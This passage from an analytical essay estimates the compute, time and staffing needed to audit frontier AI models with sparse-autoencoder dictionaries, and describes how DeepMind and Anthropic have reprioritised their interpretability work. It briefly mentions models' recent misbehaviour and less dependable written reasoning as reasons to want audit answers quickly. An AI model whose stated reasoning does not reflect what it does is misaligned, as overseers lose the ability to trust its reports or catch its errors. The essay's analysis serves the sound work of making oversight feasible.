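Auditors can avoid most of this cost by adding the errors back, as they do in attribution graphs, and accepting that part of the computation stays unexplained.

Finding the circuits would be hard even with a perfect list of features. *Not All Attention Is Equal* points out that one output token can depend on many attention heads across many layers, and that this influence may become more diffuse in larger models. Yin and colleagues note that some methods learn a separate on-off gate for every possible connection. Two sites with a billion latents each would need 10¹⁸ gates. The table's figures for nearly all features don't include the cost of finding circuits.

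Sparse models, long traces and frequent updates all make parity more likely, and their effects can multiply. At 15 per cent per version, a developer that retrained every dictionary from scratch would pass parity with the seventh version. For a model ten times larger, it would take only four versions if latents grew with parameters and data grew too. Auditors can partly offset each of these pressures cheaply. They can label experts for almost nothing, read traces at one site before reading every site, and update old dictionaries instead of replacing them. Each of these measures weakens their claim to have looked everywhere, so parity is most likely for a developer or regulator that won't accept those gaps.

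### Compared with the whole research budget

The final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only 9.6 per cent went on the final runs of models it released. The share was 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its rival MiniMax, over slightly different periods.

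For a company like OpenAI in 2024, auditing every released model at parity with its final training run would therefore add just under 10 per cent to the research compute bill. Today's catalogue, at 18 per cent of the final run, would add less than 2 per cent. If data stays fixed and the number of latents grows with parameters, the dictionaries would take as much compute as the final run at four times today's model size, and as much as the whole research budget at about 25 times. Measuring against the whole budget postpones the problem but doesn't change how fast the audit's compute grows, and it makes no practical difference to using dictionary learning to account for nearly all features.

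The choice also matters for competition. A company that copies what others have discovered needs fewer experiments, so its final run takes up a larger share of its budget. At MiniMax's share, an audit at parity would add 22.6 per cent to research compute, more than twice as much as at OpenAI. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because Z.ai doesn't fit it and MiniMax's share would fall to about 12 per cent without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain.

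Denain and Wu measure spending, not operations. They assume that pre-training uses 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak speed, and that reinforcement learning uses less. Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8 per cent when training dictionaries. If both figures held for one developer, dictionary training's share of spending would be about half its share of operations, or about 7 per cent instead of 15. But the teams used different chips, and the developer would also have to pay for storage.

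A company deciding whether it can afford audits should compare their cost with its whole budget. For a rule that applies to each new model, the final training run is a more useful comparison because an outsider can estimate its compute from the model's size and the amount of training data.

### Weeks and people

An audit can use much less compute than training and still delay a release. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and the developer then uses the whole cluster for the audit. At the same efficiency, dictionaries that need 15 per cent of the training compute take about two weeks, and those that need 31 per cent take about four. If the developer can spare only a tenth of the cluster, the 15 per cent case takes 135 days, longer than the training run.

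The developer could shorten this by training dictionaries on an unfinished version of the model and updating them at the end. But labelling has to wait for the dictionaries, and investigations that use the labels have to wait for the labelling. Fifty people would need five weeks to review 10,000 results, which would cost 1.5 per cent as much as the training run but take well over a third as long.

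Hiring more reviewers may not be possible. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, because auditors can't check a role that none of them understands. He also said auditors mainly need access to people, and a million documents are no more useful to them than none. If he's right, an audit also takes up the time of the developer's engineers, which none of the totals above include.

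More compute can't easily replace this kind of help. An agent can summarise a million documents overnight, but someone has to know which decision during training would explain a strange result. The field also has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, so a developer can't know how many qualified people it needs until it has chosen what to check. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify a slowdown in AI development. The lack of an agreed way to audit even a single model was a problem for that proposal.

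### What developers have chosen to pay for

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority in 2025, mainly because they had not proved useful enough. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to reduce reconstruction error. Nanda and colleagues now think this focus was a mistake, because nobody knew what a lower error would let them do. When they tried SAEs on practical tasks, such as building classifiers that would still work on unfamiliar text, the results were mostly poor. They still consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, which is the purpose of a catalogue.

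The team could clearly afford large dictionaries. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its largest set yet, less than three weeks after the team announced its change of direction on 1 December 2025, so most of the work must have come before the announcement. But Gemma 3 27B is far smaller than a frontier model, and the team's remark about the expense of studying Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that cost did influence which methods it tried first. Nanda and colleagues also say they can't rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with enough time and investment. One critic replied to their post on the Alignment Forum that choosing research by its expected payoff steers people away from the breakthroughs needed.

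Anthropic's team made a similar change for somewhat different reasons. Lindsey wrote that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models' recent misbehaviour and less dependable written reasoning are reasons to want answers quickly, whatever a complete account would cost.

OpenAI may be interested in the cheaper route. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. The talks are weak evidence that the method works, but they are consistent with the same preference for getting results without first building an enormous dictionary.

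Given these decisions, audits at the leading companies will probably stay cheap for the next year or two, since the companies are mostly paying for targeted investigations and monitoring. The decisions are little help in estimating what a catalogue of a frontier model would cost. No developer has published the compute used for one, and the largest model with a published overhead ratio for dictionaries at every layer is still Gemma 2 9B, from 2024.
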